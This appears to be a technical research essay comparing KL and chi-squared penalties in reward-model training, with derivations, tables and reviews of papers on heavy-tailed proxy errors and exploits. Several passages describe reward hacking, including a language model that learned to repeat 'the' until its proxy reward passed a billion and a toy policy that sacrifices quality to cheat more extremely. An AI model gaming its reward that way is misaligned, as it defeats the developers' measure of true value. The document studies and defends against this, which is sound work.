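In practice, a developer has to find an output before training can make it more common. Someone who draws a million responses has a 0.1% chance of seeing one worth more than 1,000. The KL divergence of 0.15 nats doesn't reflect this difficulty. Imitating a policy takes about exp(KL) samples, which would be one or two here, only if the log of the density ratio stays close to its average. That log is about 16 for the rare outputs and −0.01 for all the others.

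The number of samples therefore also limits the gain, under either penalty. A developer who picks from 1,000 sampled responses can do no better than always taking the best one, which is worth 13.5 on average under this Pareto distribution, for a gain of 12. With a million samples, the gain is at most 134. Aouad and colleagues prove a similar limit for preference data. The comparisons provide no way to tell unseen responses apart, so the gain cannot exceed the expected advantage of the best compared response, or of the average response if that is better. For a Gaussian V, this caps the useful KL budget at roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt.

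Their measurements also bear on whether heavy-tailed values are realistic. If V were Pareto with exponent 2, the gain should grow as the square root of the number of comparisons, but this curve fitted clearly worse than a Gaussian one in every setting they tested. An exponential V is harder to exclude because it predicts logarithmic growth, which fitted the smallest proxy almost as well as the Gaussian curve. They drew 600 responses per prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about outputs much rarer than one in 600.

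Sampling from a partly trained policy makes the search easier. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where, before training, experts must find and label rare outputs that a proxy overrates. Suppose there are 100 such outputs, with a combined probability of 0.1%. The paper's theorem implies that 71,000 labelled samples from the reference policy are too few to make training safe with 95% confidence. About 1,500 are enough if they come from the paper's "envelope", a distribution that favours outputs that training on the proxy might make the policy produce. Sampling this way also makes it easier to find rare outputs that deserve their scores.

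When V has a Pareto distribution, one round of linear reweighting at 0.69 nats raises the probability of an output worth more than 1,000 from one in a billion to three in a million. But it also makes the tail of V heavier, so V has infinite variance under the new policy. This is a problem for a second round that uses the new policy as the reference.

When V has infinite variance, bounding the chi-squared divergence also stops limiting the gain. Take a Pareto V with exponent 1.5. Raising the probability of outputs above a million from 10⁻⁹ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ gives a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a gain of about 95. Raising the probability of outputs above a trillion from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁹ gives the same divergence and a gain of about 3,000. There is no best policy at that divergence, just as there was none at a fixed KL divergence with exponent 3. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues that makes linear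 reweighting optimal therefore assumes a finite second moment. Their result extends to higher Rényi orders, which allow heavier tails, but the weights then grow more slowly with the score. At order 4, weights grow with the cube root of the score above the threshold, and V needs only a finite moment of order 4/3.

### Right and wrong answers

Many tasks have a best possible result, such as a valid proof. When V has an upper limit and the scores are accurate, the choice of penalty hardly matters, because both rules soon get close to the maximum. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the true reward to be uniform between 0 and 1, so its mean equals the rate at which a response beats one from the reference policy. For that distribution, the linear rule gives up 3.7% of the gain at 1 nat and 1.1% at 2 nats.

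Errors change the comparison. Suppose that half of the reference policy's answers are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0), and that the score adds a Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.5. By the factorization, exponential tilting makes the odds of a right answer exp(1/b) to one. At b = 0.5, 88% of answers are right, and the KL is 0.33 nats from value plus 0.50 from error. At b = 0.25, 98.2% are right, and the two parts are 0.60 and 2.00 nats. At b = 0.125, 99.97% are right, and error accounts for 8 of the 8.7 nats. Without errors in the score, perfect accuracy would require only log 2 = 0.69 nats. Once accuracy is nearly perfect, almost all further KL comes from favoring answers with larger errors.

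The linear rule loses less. The table shows the share of wrong answers that remain at the same KL divergence, with the lowest achievable share in the last column.

| KL (nats) | Exponential | Linear | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 17.7% | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| 1.64 | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 4.85 | 0.31% | 0.084% | 0.081% |

At 1.64 nats, the linear rule leaves fewer than half as many wrong answers as the exponential rule and is nearly as good as any rule based on these scores can be. This happens even though the error is Gaussian and the comparison uses KL, the divergence for which exponential tilting is supposed to be optimal.

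### Weights that follow expected value

Exponential tilting raises the proxy reward the most per nat of KL divergence. As in the Gaussian case, the true gain for given weights depends only on the curve E[V | U = u], the average true value at each score u. Maximizing the true gain is therefore the same problem with E[V | U] in place of U, and the best weights per nat are proportional to exp(E[V | U]/b). These match exponential tilting of the raw score only if the curve is a rising straight line.

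Barnes, Dytso and colleagues (2023), in *L^1 Estimation*, give four proofs that, under Gaussian error, the conditional mean is linear only when the underlying variable is Gaussian. They also cite a stability result showing that if the conditional mean is nearly linear, the variable must be nearly Gaussian. So under independent Gaussian error, exponential tilting of the raw score is exactly the best rule for true value if and only if V is Gaussian.

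The shape of the curve follows from an identity that *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (2021) traces to Tweedie, Robbins and Esposito:

E[V | U = u] = u + σ_X² × (slope of log f at u),

where f is the density of the scores under the reference policy. The second term is usually negative at high scores, and it is the discount that a sceptical reader should apply to them.

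| True value | Slope of log f at high scores | Expected true value at score u |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −u/σ² | a fixed fraction of u |
| Exponential, mean 1 | about −1 | about u − σ_X² |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | about −4/u | about u − 4σ_X²/u |
| Right or wrong | steepens with u | levels off at 1 |

For exponential and Pareto values, the curve is nearly straight at the top, so large weights on the highest scores are justified, and the linear rule loses a lot of true value by giving them smaller ones. For right and wrong answers, the curve is S-shaped. In the example above, an answer with a score of 1 is right with probability 88%, one with a score of 1.5 with probability 98%, and one with a score of 2 with probability 99.8%. Exponential tilting at b = 0.25 still gives a score of 2 more than seven times the weight of a score of 1.5.

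A larger error can reverse the ranking again. If its standard deviation is 2 instead of 0.5, the curve is almost straight over the scores that usually occur, and the linear rule loses about 7% of the true gain at 1 nat, close to the Gaussian result. When V is bounded, the linear rule does better only if the scores are accurate enough to reach the flat part of the curve.

A developer who knows the curve can avoid both losses by replacing each score with its expected true value before training. This makes exponential tilting optimal again, and in the example it cuts the wrong answers at 1.64 nats from 4.7% to 2.0%. If the error were Gaussian with a known variance, the developer could use the identity to make this correction without any labels. Otherwise, the correction requires labelled examples that cover the outputs training will favour. Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the loss from an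 imperfect correction by the variance of the remaining error on the labelled outputs, multiplied by the largest ratio by which a policy on the path between the trained and ideal policies can exceed the labelling distribution. In their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the proxy with labels from the envelope reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with labels from the reference policy did not.

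*Chasing the Tail* similarly calculates that a proxy that orders the best 10% of responses correctly comes close to the optimal win rate at moderate KL divergence, even if it misgrades all the rest. The reference policy rarely produces such good responses, so the experiments used responses from stronger models to refine the grading criteria. On finance questions, the trained model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 37.2% with the initial criteria to 49.6% with criteria refined on several diverse pairs of strong responses.

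## What each penalty guarantees, and the gain lost by relying on it

A developer who doesn't know the shape of the reward errors may want a guarantee that covers a whole class of them. The KL divergence gives a guarantee for errors with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and the chi-squared divergence gives one for all errors with finite variance. But relying on the chi-squared guarantee loses much of the true gain if, for example, value and error are Gaussian, independent and have equal variance. A developer who trains only while that guarantee keeps improving then stops at about half a nat and gets a third of the true gain they could have had at 4 nats. Stopping early causes about nine tenths of that loss, and the linear shape of the weights causes the rest.

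### Two limits on the average error

Write s for the standard deviation of the error X under the reference policy, and call the rise in the average error, from the reference policy to the new one, the error shift. Since the density ratio w averages 1,

error shift = E₀[(w − 1)(X − E₀[X])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. These are √(chi-squared) for the first factor and s for the second, so

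error shift ≤ s √(chi-squared).

This is the limit already used in the Gaussian case.

For KL, the error has to be sub-Gaussian with some parameter s, which means that the average of exp(t(X − E₀[X])) is at most exp(s²t²/2) for every t. A Gaussian meets this condition with s equal to its standard deviation. The limit then follows from the inequality that capped the proxy gain at √(2 KL) in the Gaussian case. Its general form, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, holds for any function g of the output:

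KL ≥ E₀[wg] − log E₀[exp(g)].

(To see why, note that E₀[wg] − KL is the new policy's average of log(exp(g)/w), and the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average.) Setting g = t(X − E₀[X]) and choosing the best t, as before, gives

error shift ≤ s √(2 KL).

Suppose that exponential tilting moves a Gaussian error by 3 standard deviations. The KL divergence is 4.5 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 8,100, so the KL limit is 3s and the chi-squared limit is 90s. The KL limit is exactly right here, and the chi-squared limit is thirty times too high. (Linear weights that move the error equally far have a chi-squared divergence of about 215, which brings the limit down to 15s.)

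A rare, large error makes the chi-squared limit the tighter one. Suppose the error is 100 on one output in a million and zero on the rest. Its standard deviation is only 0.1, but its sub-Gaussian parameter is about 19, because the sub-Gaussian bound must hold at every argument of the moment generating function. In the Gaussian case, the linear rule with its threshold at t = 2 has a KL divergence of 4.16 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 79. For a policy with the same divergences here, the error shift is at most 0.9 by the chi-squared limit and at most 55 by the KL limit.

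### Which errors each divergence controls

*Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (Agrawal and Horel, 2021) shows, for any convex f, when the divergence E₀[f(w)] limits the shift in the average of a given quantity. This depends on how fast f grows for large density ratios. The faster f grows, the heavier the quantity's tails can be.

| Divergence | Errors whose average it can limit |
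|---|---|
| Total variation, Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon | bounded errors only |
| KL | errors for which exp(t·\|X\|) has a finite average for some positive t |
| Chi-squared | errors with finite variance |
| E₀[(w − 1)⁴] | errors for which \|X\| to the power 4/3 has a finite average |

The boundaries are sharp because, for any error outside the class for a divergence, some policy has a finite divergence from the reference policy but an infinite average of |X|. For KL, this result is close to the theorem of Kwa and colleagues about heavy-tailed rewards, but it is derived differently.

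The limit s√(2 KL) holds for every policy if and only if the error is sub-Gaussian, but the KL class also includes errors that are not. One example is an exponential error with standard deviation 1. At 5 nats, its average can rise by 7.1, compared with 3.2 for a Gaussian error with the same standard deviation. A developer who relies on the KL limit therefore needs to know more about the error than that its tail is light.

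### From the error to the true value

True gain is proxy gain minus the error shift, so any limit on the error shift gives a guarantee. Take Gaussian scores with standard deviation σ, and assume that the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter s. Exponential tilting that raises the average score by m standard deviations has √(2 KL) = m, which gives

true gain ≥ (σ − s) m.

If s is below σ, this guarantee grows for as long as training continues, so it never gives the developer a reason to stop. In the running case with σ_V = σ_X, the guaranteed gain at 4 nats is 1.17σ_V, while the actual gain is 2.0σ_V. The guarantee doesn't require value and error to be independent. But it does depend on the assumption about the tail, which data from the reference policy can't confirm because the policy almost never produces outputs there.

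Laidlaw and colleagues avoid the assumption by using the correlation r between proxy reward and true value. Their Theorem 5.1, in the notation used here, is

true gain ≥ (σ_V/r) × (m − √(1 − r²) √(chi-squared)).

The proof uses S and T, the score and value rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The difference S − rT has variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r², so by Cauchy–Schwarz its average can rise by at most √(1 − r²) √(chi-squared). That rise equals m − r × (true gain / σ_V), and rearranging gives the theorem. When value and error are uncorrelated, the theorem's limit is the proxy gain minus σ_X √(chi-squared), the same as the first limit in this section.

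The factor 1/r looks odd, since it seems to reward a poor proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that it doesn't. The proxy gain m can never exceed √(chi-squared), so the bound is at most

σ_V √(chi-squared) × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r,

and the last factor rises with r. It is 0.41 at r = 0.707 and about r/2 for a weak correlation.

The theorem also covers tasks with many steps, such as controlling traffic, but the divergence must then compare how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a penalty only compares the policies' choices within each situation, then for any correlation below 1 there is a task in which the penalized objective improves while the true reward falls. The two comparisons are the same for a language model that answers a single prompt.

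### The exact worst case

Theorem 5.1 leaves some of the guarantee unclaimed. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the lowest true gain that any true value with correlation r could produce:

true gain ≥ σ_V × (r m − √(1 − r²) √(chi-squared − m²)).

They derive it with Lagrange multipliers, but splitting the true value into two parts is quicker. Write T = rS + √(1 − r²) N, where N has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the score. The first part contributes r m to the gain. The second contributes √(1 − r²) times the average of N under the new policy. Since N is uncorrelated with S, subtracting a straight line in S from the density ratio doesn't change this average:

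E₀[wN] = E₀[(w − 1 − mS) N].

The term w − 1 − mS has mean square chi-squared − m², so the minimum follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. It is reached when N is proportional to −(w − 1 − mS). In this worst case, true value is low exactly where the policy has raised an output's probability by more than the best straight-line fit to the score, 1 + mS, predicts.

If the weights already lie on a straight line, there is nothing left over to exploit. Suppose that b is large enough for the linear rule to cut off no outputs. Then w = 1 + (U − E₀[U])/b, both m and √(chi-squared) equal σ/b, and the second term vanishes. The true gain is then an identity:

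true gain = Cov(U, V)/b.

The chi-squared penalty's guarantee holds for light or heavy tails and for any dependence between value and error, as long as the variances are finite. The gain is always the covariance of the weights with the true value, and under this penalty the weights are the score, shifted and rescaled. A developer who knows the covariance of the score with the true value under the reference policy can therefore calculate the gain.

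This holds only while the weights stay positive, which requires b to be at least the distance from the mean score down to the lowest possible score. For scores with a Pareto distribution of exponent 3 and minimum 1, that distance is 0.5, and the rule can raise the average score by 1.73 standard deviations (0.69 nats) before it clips any weights to zero. Up to that point, the true gain is the same whether the tail comes from value or from error.

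Pass-or-fail scores are an even better case, because weights that depend only on the score are always linear in it when it has two possible values. Suppose an automatic checker passes 10% of the reference policy's answers. A policy that produces only passing answers, in their original proportions, raises the average score by 3 standard deviations with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the reference policy, and its true gain is exactly 3rσ_V. Optimizing with either penalty leads to this policy as b shrinks, so the choice between them loses no true reward here.

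### Where the guarantee peaks

Gaussian scores have no minimum, so the linear rule always cuts some of them off, and the leftover term grows as the threshold rises. The table compares the linear rule's true gain with the two lower bounds, all in units of σ_V. It uses r = 0.707, the correlation when value and error have equal variance.

| KL (nats) | Proxy gain m | True gain, Gaussian case | Exact worst case (Liu and colleagues) | Theorem 5.1 (Laidlaw and colleagues) |
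|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 0.98 | 1.25 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 2.18 | 1.90 | 1.35 | −0.42 | −0.45 |
| 4.16 | 2.68 | 1.89 | −4.10 | −5.10 |

The exact worst-case gain peaks at 0.43σ_V, at about half a nat. Past 1.7 nats it is negative, so the policy could be worse than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training on the proxy reward minus σ√(1 − r²) times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which amounts to maximizing their bound. Here, training on that objective would stop slightly later, at about two thirds of a nat.

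No policy has a higher guaranteed gain than the linear rule at its peak, because linear weights have the lowest chi-squared divergence for a given proxy gain. The exponential rule's guaranteed gain peaks at 0.23σ_V, at 0.19 nats, and falls to zero at 0.63 nats. If the developer knows only a correlation and that the variance is finite, the linear rule's peak guaranteed gain is nearly double the exponential rule's.

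But a developer who stops at the peak to keep the guarantee gives up true reward if the errors turn out to be Gaussian. At 4 nats the exponential rule would have gained 2.0σ_V and the linear rule 1.86σ_V, compared with 0.65σ_V at the peak. The linear weights account for 0.14σ_V of the 1.35σ_V loss, and stopping at half a nat accounts for the other 1.21σ_V. So most of the loss in this case has little to do with which penalty the developer uses, and a KL penalty strong enough to hold the policy at half a nat would lose nearly as much.

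Raising the reward model's correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 only moves the peak of the exact worst case from 1.2 nats to about 3 nats.

At the peak, the worst case behind these numbers is a true value that is flat above the linear rule's threshold and falls steeply below it. The score then separates bad answers from acceptable ones but carries no information about which acceptable answers are better. A reward model could easily be like that. Beyond the peak, the worst-case true value starts to fall as the score rises, so pushing further lowers the true reward.

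Labels can distinguish this reward model from one that ranks the best answers correctly, but a correlation alone can't. The 10,000 rated responses in the earlier example would be enough to estimate the linear policy's true gain at 4.16 nats, which is 1.89σ_V, with a standard error below 0.1σ_V. A developer who has such ratings can check the policy directly and doesn't need to stop optimizing where the worst-case guarantee stops. The low chi-squared divergence is therefore more useful for reducing the number of ratings that evaluation needs than as an input to the bound.

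### When the bound rules out a real improvement

Sometimes the bound is no help at any distance from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1 there is a problem in which some policy improves both the proxy reward and the true value, but their lower bound is never positive. (They also prove that for every such correlation there is a problem in which maximizing the bound finds the best policy.)

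With r = 0.5, the construction reduces to two prompts. The first appears two thirds of the time and has one good response and one bad one, which the reference policy gives equally often. The second has only one possible response.

| Outcome | Probability under the reference policy | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, good response | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| First prompt, bad response | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |
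| Second prompt, only response | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

Always giving the good response raises the true value by 0.82σ_V. Theorem 5.1 guarantees only a change of at least −0.60σ_V, and the exact worst case is −0.41σ_V. Smaller steps in the same direction shrink the gain and both bounds in proportion, so both bounds stay negative however small the step.

The correlation here is pooled across both prompts. Much of the disagreement between score and value therefore comes from differences between the prompts, and the policy can't control which prompt arrives. Within the first prompt the correlation is perfect, and either bound applied there gives the true gain exactly. A developer who uses these bounds on a language model should therefore estimate the correlation within prompts. A pooled estimate can be too low, as it is here, or too high if the reward model recognizes easy prompts but can't rank the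 answers to any one of them.

### Guarantees from a finite number of comparisons

So far the reward model has been fixed, with known properties. Huang and colleagues, who combine the chi-squared penalty with a KL term, start one step earlier, with n human comparisons between pairs of responses from the reference policy. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and R, that the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference in reward through a logistic curve (the Bradley–Terry model), and that the set of policies under consideration contains the best one for their objective. Their Theorem 3.1 compares the trained policy with any other policy the developer might have wanted, called the comparator. With a well-chosen penalty coefficient, and with high probability, the trained policy's true value falls short of the comparator's by at most a constant times

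√(C log(N)/n),

where N is the number of policies in the set. The coverage term C is the comparator's average density ratio, which equals 1 + chi-squared.

The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is proportional to C, and C grows very quickly. For a Gaussian score and an exponentially tilted comparator it is exp(m²), or 55 at m = 2 and about 8,100 at m = 3. Competing with the second comparator takes about 150 times as much data as competing with the first. For linear comparators with the same proxy gains, C is about 13 and 216. (Gaussian scores are unbounded, so they fall outside the theorem's assumptions, but the growth rates carry over to scores that are close to Gaussian over a wide range.)

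This is another reason to stop early. Ignoring constants, n comparisons cover exponential comparators up to about (log n)/2 nats and linear ones up to about log n nats.

The theorem shows how the required number of comparisons scales, but its constants are too large for planning a labelling budget. The bound contains a factor of exp(2R), which Huang and colleagues attribute to the Bradley–Terry model itself. At R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, and the required number of comparisons grows with its square.

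The coefficient b is also hard to choose. The bound includes a term b·C for keeping the policy too close to the reference and a term proportional to 1/(bn) for exploiting errors in the learned reward. The best b depends on C, and therefore on which comparator the developer has in mind. Setting b proportional to 1/√n doesn't require knowing C, but it makes the bound on the shortfall proportional to C instead of √C. Huang and colleagues show that for policies built from a reward model, some value of b does well against all comparators at once, but they know of no way to find it from data.

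They contrast this with standard KL-based training, for which earlier analyses needed the data to cover every policy in the set. A 2025 result, cited by Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, has since weakened that contrast by giving KL-regularized learning a guarantee under coverage of a single policy. The 2026 paper's own theorems concern training that collects fresh comparisons as the policy changes. For a broad class of divergences, including KL, the total shortfall over T rounds then grows only as log T. But this shortfall is measured in reward minus penalty, so a policy can do well by that measure while the penalty keeps its true reward far below the best possible. Pure chi-squared is outside the class because it can give outputs zero weight.

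### What a chi-squared limit does to rare abilities

Cauchy–Schwarz applies to any quantity, including one that is 1 when a response has some property and 0 otherwise. If the reference policy produces such responses with probability p, the new policy produces them with probability at most

p + √(chi-squared × p(1 − p)).

In the Gaussian case, the guarantee peaks at a chi-squared divergence of 0.95. A policy within that limit could raise a success rate of 20% to as much as 59%. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, the same limit caps the new success rate at 0.1%. Even a chi-squared divergence of 79 allows a success rate of only 0.9%, whereas a policy limited only by the corresponding KL divergence of 4.16 nats could reach 35%.

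A chi-squared constraint limits rare successes as much as rare mistakes, by the same arithmetic as for the error of 100 on one output in a million. It is therefore a serious restriction unless the reference policy is already fairly capable, in which case there is also less gain to lose. Laidlaw and colleagues note that if the reference policy is within some distance of the best achievable true value, any policy for which their bound is at least zero is within that distance too.

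## Errors that defeat exponential tilting, and how linear reweighting fares

Linear weights give up some true reward but protect against certain errors. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's outputs are exploits, which score very well but are very bad. At 0.17 nats, the linear rule then gains 0.37 in true reward and the exponential rule gains 0.08. Without the exploits, they would have gained 0.54 and 0.58 respectively. The contrast is greater with heavy-tailed errors, because a KL limit doesn't cap the damage they do. But the linear rule also goes wrong in every example below once the developer weakens the penalty far enough.

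### Unlimited score at almost no KL

When the error is the Pareto variable with exponent 3 and the true value is an independent standard Gaussian, a policy can raise the average score by 1,500 almost entirely through error. It does this by moving one millionth of its probability onto outputs with errors above a billion, the same construction that produced huge true gains when the Pareto variable was the true value. The KL divergence is about 0.00005 nats, which limits the rise in the average true value to 0.01 standard deviations.

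Kwa and colleagues prove the general result in Corollary 1. If the true value is light-tailed and the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while their true value approaches a level no higher than the reference policy's. The result doesn't require value and error to be independent.

Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence would more likely grow along with the reward, which could let the true value grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, a policy can change the quality of its responses, how often it cheats and how extreme each cheat is. More extreme cheating raises the score while adding very little KL divergence, so once the score is high, the policy does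 best to sacrifice quality and cheat more extremely. They conjecture that the true value then stays near its starting level.

Kwa and colleagues also produced the effect in a small training run. They used a reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared in a response. They then trained a language model with a billion parameters, adjusting the KL penalty towards a fixed target. The model first wrote reasonable text with a few too many uses of "the". Later its responses contained very many of them, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

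A chi-squared limit rules out the one-in-a-million policy, whose chi-squared divergence is about 10¹⁵. As before, a policy with a divergence of 1 can raise the average of this Pareto error by at most 0.87. If its average score is at least the reference policy's, its true value can therefore be at most 0.87 below the reference policy's, however value and error depend on each other.

Zhang and colleagues prove a stronger limit for errors with moderately heavy tails. If the tail falls like exp(−x^θ), the average can rise by at most a constant multiple of (D + a constant)^(1/θ), where D is the Rényi divergence of any order above 1. With θ = ½ and order 2, the limit grows as the square of log(1 + chi-squared), which is much slower than √(chi-squared) when the divergence is large. Pareto tails are too heavy for this theorem, so for Pareto errors the developer has to rely on the Cauchy–Schwarz limit,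 which needs a finite variance.

### Selecting harder and gaining less

To show that the problem is not specific to KL divergence, Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler optimization method that keeps only outputs scoring at least t. Their Theorem 5 assumes that the true value V and the error X are independent and that V has a finite mean. X must be subexponential, meaning that when the sum of two independent draws is very large, one draw almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The tail of V must also be lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Under these conditions, the average true value of the selected outputs approaches the reference average as t grows.

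This happens because a heavy tail is nearly flat over short distances. An output with true value v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v. With the Pareto error and t = 100, an output with v = 2 passes only 6% more often than one with v = 0. Selecting at that threshold therefore leaves the distribution of true values nearly unchanged.

The linear rule has the same weakness. Its weight above the threshold, U − t, is the sum of the selection rules' weights over every threshold from t upward. Its true gain is therefore a weighted average of their gains, and if those vanish for large t, so does the linear rule's. The table shows both rules' gains for a standard Gaussian value and the Pareto error.

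| Threshold t | True gain, keeping scores above t | True gain, linear rule | Chi-squared, linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 43 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 390 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 3,800 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 4 million |

The linear rule gains the most, about 1.1, at a threshold near 2.3 and a chi-squared divergence of about 14. A developer who limits the divergence to about that level gets nearly all the true value that linear weights can extract from these scores, but loses almost all of it by continuing to lower the coefficient b. Linear weights alone don't protect against heavy-tailed error, so the developer still has to keep the penalty strong.

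Kwa and colleagues found the same rise and fall in simulations of best-of-n sampling, with n up to 65,536. The true value had a standard deviation of 2, and the error had a standard deviation of 1 in most cases. The true value of the chosen output kept rising when the error was Gaussian. When the error was lognormal or Student-t, it peaked in most cases at an n between 100 and 1,000 and then declined. It never rose significantly above zero when the error followed a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance.

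A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected to calling this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", since the true value only returns to where it was before training. The authors replied that they had chosen to study independent errors, which can't push the true value below its starting level. Worse outcomes require errors that depend on the true value, and those errors don't need to be heavy-tailed.

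### Light-tailed errors that depend on the true value

A KL penalty works if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. Independence matters because errors are then equally common among good and bad outputs. Another reader of the post gives an example where the error isn't independent. Smiles usually indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more artificial smiling faces than people. A score based on smiles might have a bounded error, which is as light-tailed as possible, and still lead an optimizer to the wrong outputs.

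Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why the large model's score eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments. Independent, light-tailed errors can't produce such a fall, and Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in the open reward models they tested. They infer that responses with large errors probably also had features that lowered the large model's score. They acknowledge other possible explanations, such as heavy-tailed errors in the models used in 2022. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but didn't measurably improve the large model's score.

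Dependence also stalls the gain in the earlier example from Kwa and colleagues, where only outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 receive errors, which have a standard deviation of 2. The following calculation shows why selecting ever higher scores brings the average true value to 1, not the 0 they give.

To score above 10 without an error, an output needs a true value above 10, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Nearly all the selected outputs therefore come from the band between −1 and 1. Within the band, an output with V = 1 needs an error of at least 9 (4.5 standard deviations), which is about 180 times as likely as the error of at least 11 (5.5 standard deviations) needed when V = −1. As the threshold rises, this ratio grows without limit and the selected outputs concentrate near the upper edge of the band. Their average true value is 0.36 at a threshold of 5, 0.57 at 10, 0.77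 at 20 and 0.96 at 100.

Linear weights have the same limit of 1. At 0.9 nats, the linear rule gains 0.62 and the exponential rule gains 0.45. As the developer weakens the penalty, the linear rule's gain falls to about 0.33 before it rises again. The exponential rule's gain falls only from 0.46 to 0.43, so it is the better rule in this range.

### One percent of exploits

In the next example, errors can lower true value, not just stop it from rising. Under the reference policy, 99% of outputs are honest, with U = V drawn from a standard Gaussian. The other 1% are exploits with U = 5 and V = −5. The error is always 0 or 10, so it is bounded and therefore light-tailed. The correlation between score and true value is 0.6, so the score looks like a moderately good proxy.

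Write a for 1/b. Exponential tilting gives exploits the probability

q = 0.01 exp(5a) / (0.99 exp(a²/2) + 0.01 exp(5a)).

It also shifts the honest outputs upward by a. The reference policy's average true value is −0.05, so

true gain = (1 − q)a − 5q + 0.05.

For the linear rule with its cut-off at t < 5, the honest outputs contribute the Gaussian expressions from before. The constant that makes the weights average to 1 is

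D = 0.99(φ(t) − tQ(t)) + 0.01(5 − t),

and the results are

q = 0.01(5 − t)/D,

true gain = (0.99Q(t) − 0.05(5 − t))/D + 0.05.

These formulas include the cut-off at zero. The table compares the rules at matched KL.

| KL (nats) | Exploits, exponential | Exploits, linear | True gain, exponential | True gain, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 4.0% | 2.6% | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 0.17 | 7.3% | 3.6% | 0.08 | 0.37 |
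| 0.40 | 14% | 5.3% | −0.14 | 0.52 |
| 0.85 | 26% | 9.2% | −0.68 | 0.62 |
| 2.07 | 54% | 27% | −2.17 | 0.00 |
| 3.98 | 91% | 78% | −4.32 | −3.27 |

The exponential rule's gain peaks at 0.13, at about 0.07 nats of KL, and falls to zero by 0.26 nats. The linear rule's gain peaks at 0.62, at 0.85 nats, and stays positive until 2.07 nats. The linear rule's peak is higher because more of its KL goes toward making good honest outputs more common. At 0.17 nats, the exponential rule makes an exploit 7.3 times as common as before, while the linear rule makes it 3.6 times as common.

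The KL guarantee for sub-Gaussian errors holds here but is too loose to be useful. This error has a standard deviation of 1.0 but a sub-Gaussian parameter of 3.3, so at 0.17 nats the guarantee allows the average error to rise by as much as 1.9, while the exponential rule's average score rises by only 0.7. A developer who knew that the error was light-tailed, but not its sub-Gaussian parameter, could easily assume that the KL penalty is safe.

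The worst-case bound of Liu and colleagues does much better, although it uses only the correlation and the divergence. At 0.17 nats it guarantees a gain of 0.34 for the linear rule, and the actual gain is 0.37. The guarantee peaks at 0.46 nats, where it is 0.40. A developer who stopped there would have a true gain of 0.55, most of the 0.62 available to the linear rule. When value and error were independent Gaussians, a developer who stopped at the peak of the guarantee missed about two thirds of the gain available at 4 nats. With exploits, continuing to 4 nats would give a policy that mostly produces exploits, under either penalty.

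(In principle, both rules recover much later. A Gaussian has no upper limit, so about one output in 3.5 million is honest and scores above 5. The linear rule's gain becomes positive again at about 9 nats and the exponential rule's at about 16. Few developers could draw enough samples to get there, and if the true value had a maximum below 5, the recovery would never come.)

### Where the protection ends

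As long as the linear rule eliminates no outputs, its true gain equals the covariance of score and true value, divided by b. The covariance here is 0.7425, positive despite the exploits. At 0.17 nats the rule eliminates only 3% of the honest outputs, and the formula gives 0.39, close to the actual gain of 0.37. At 0.85 nats the rule eliminates 41% of them, and the formula gives 1.31, more than twice the actual gain. At 2.07 nats the formula gives 4.8, but the actual gain is zero.

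The identity fails because an output's probability cannot fall below zero. As b falls further, the threshold rises, and the extra probability for high-scoring outputs has to come from honest outputs that are better than average. The exploits score higher than almost all of these, so they keep gaining probability long after the rule has begun to eliminate good outputs. A developer can watch for this by tracking the share of the reference policy's outputs that have zero weight.

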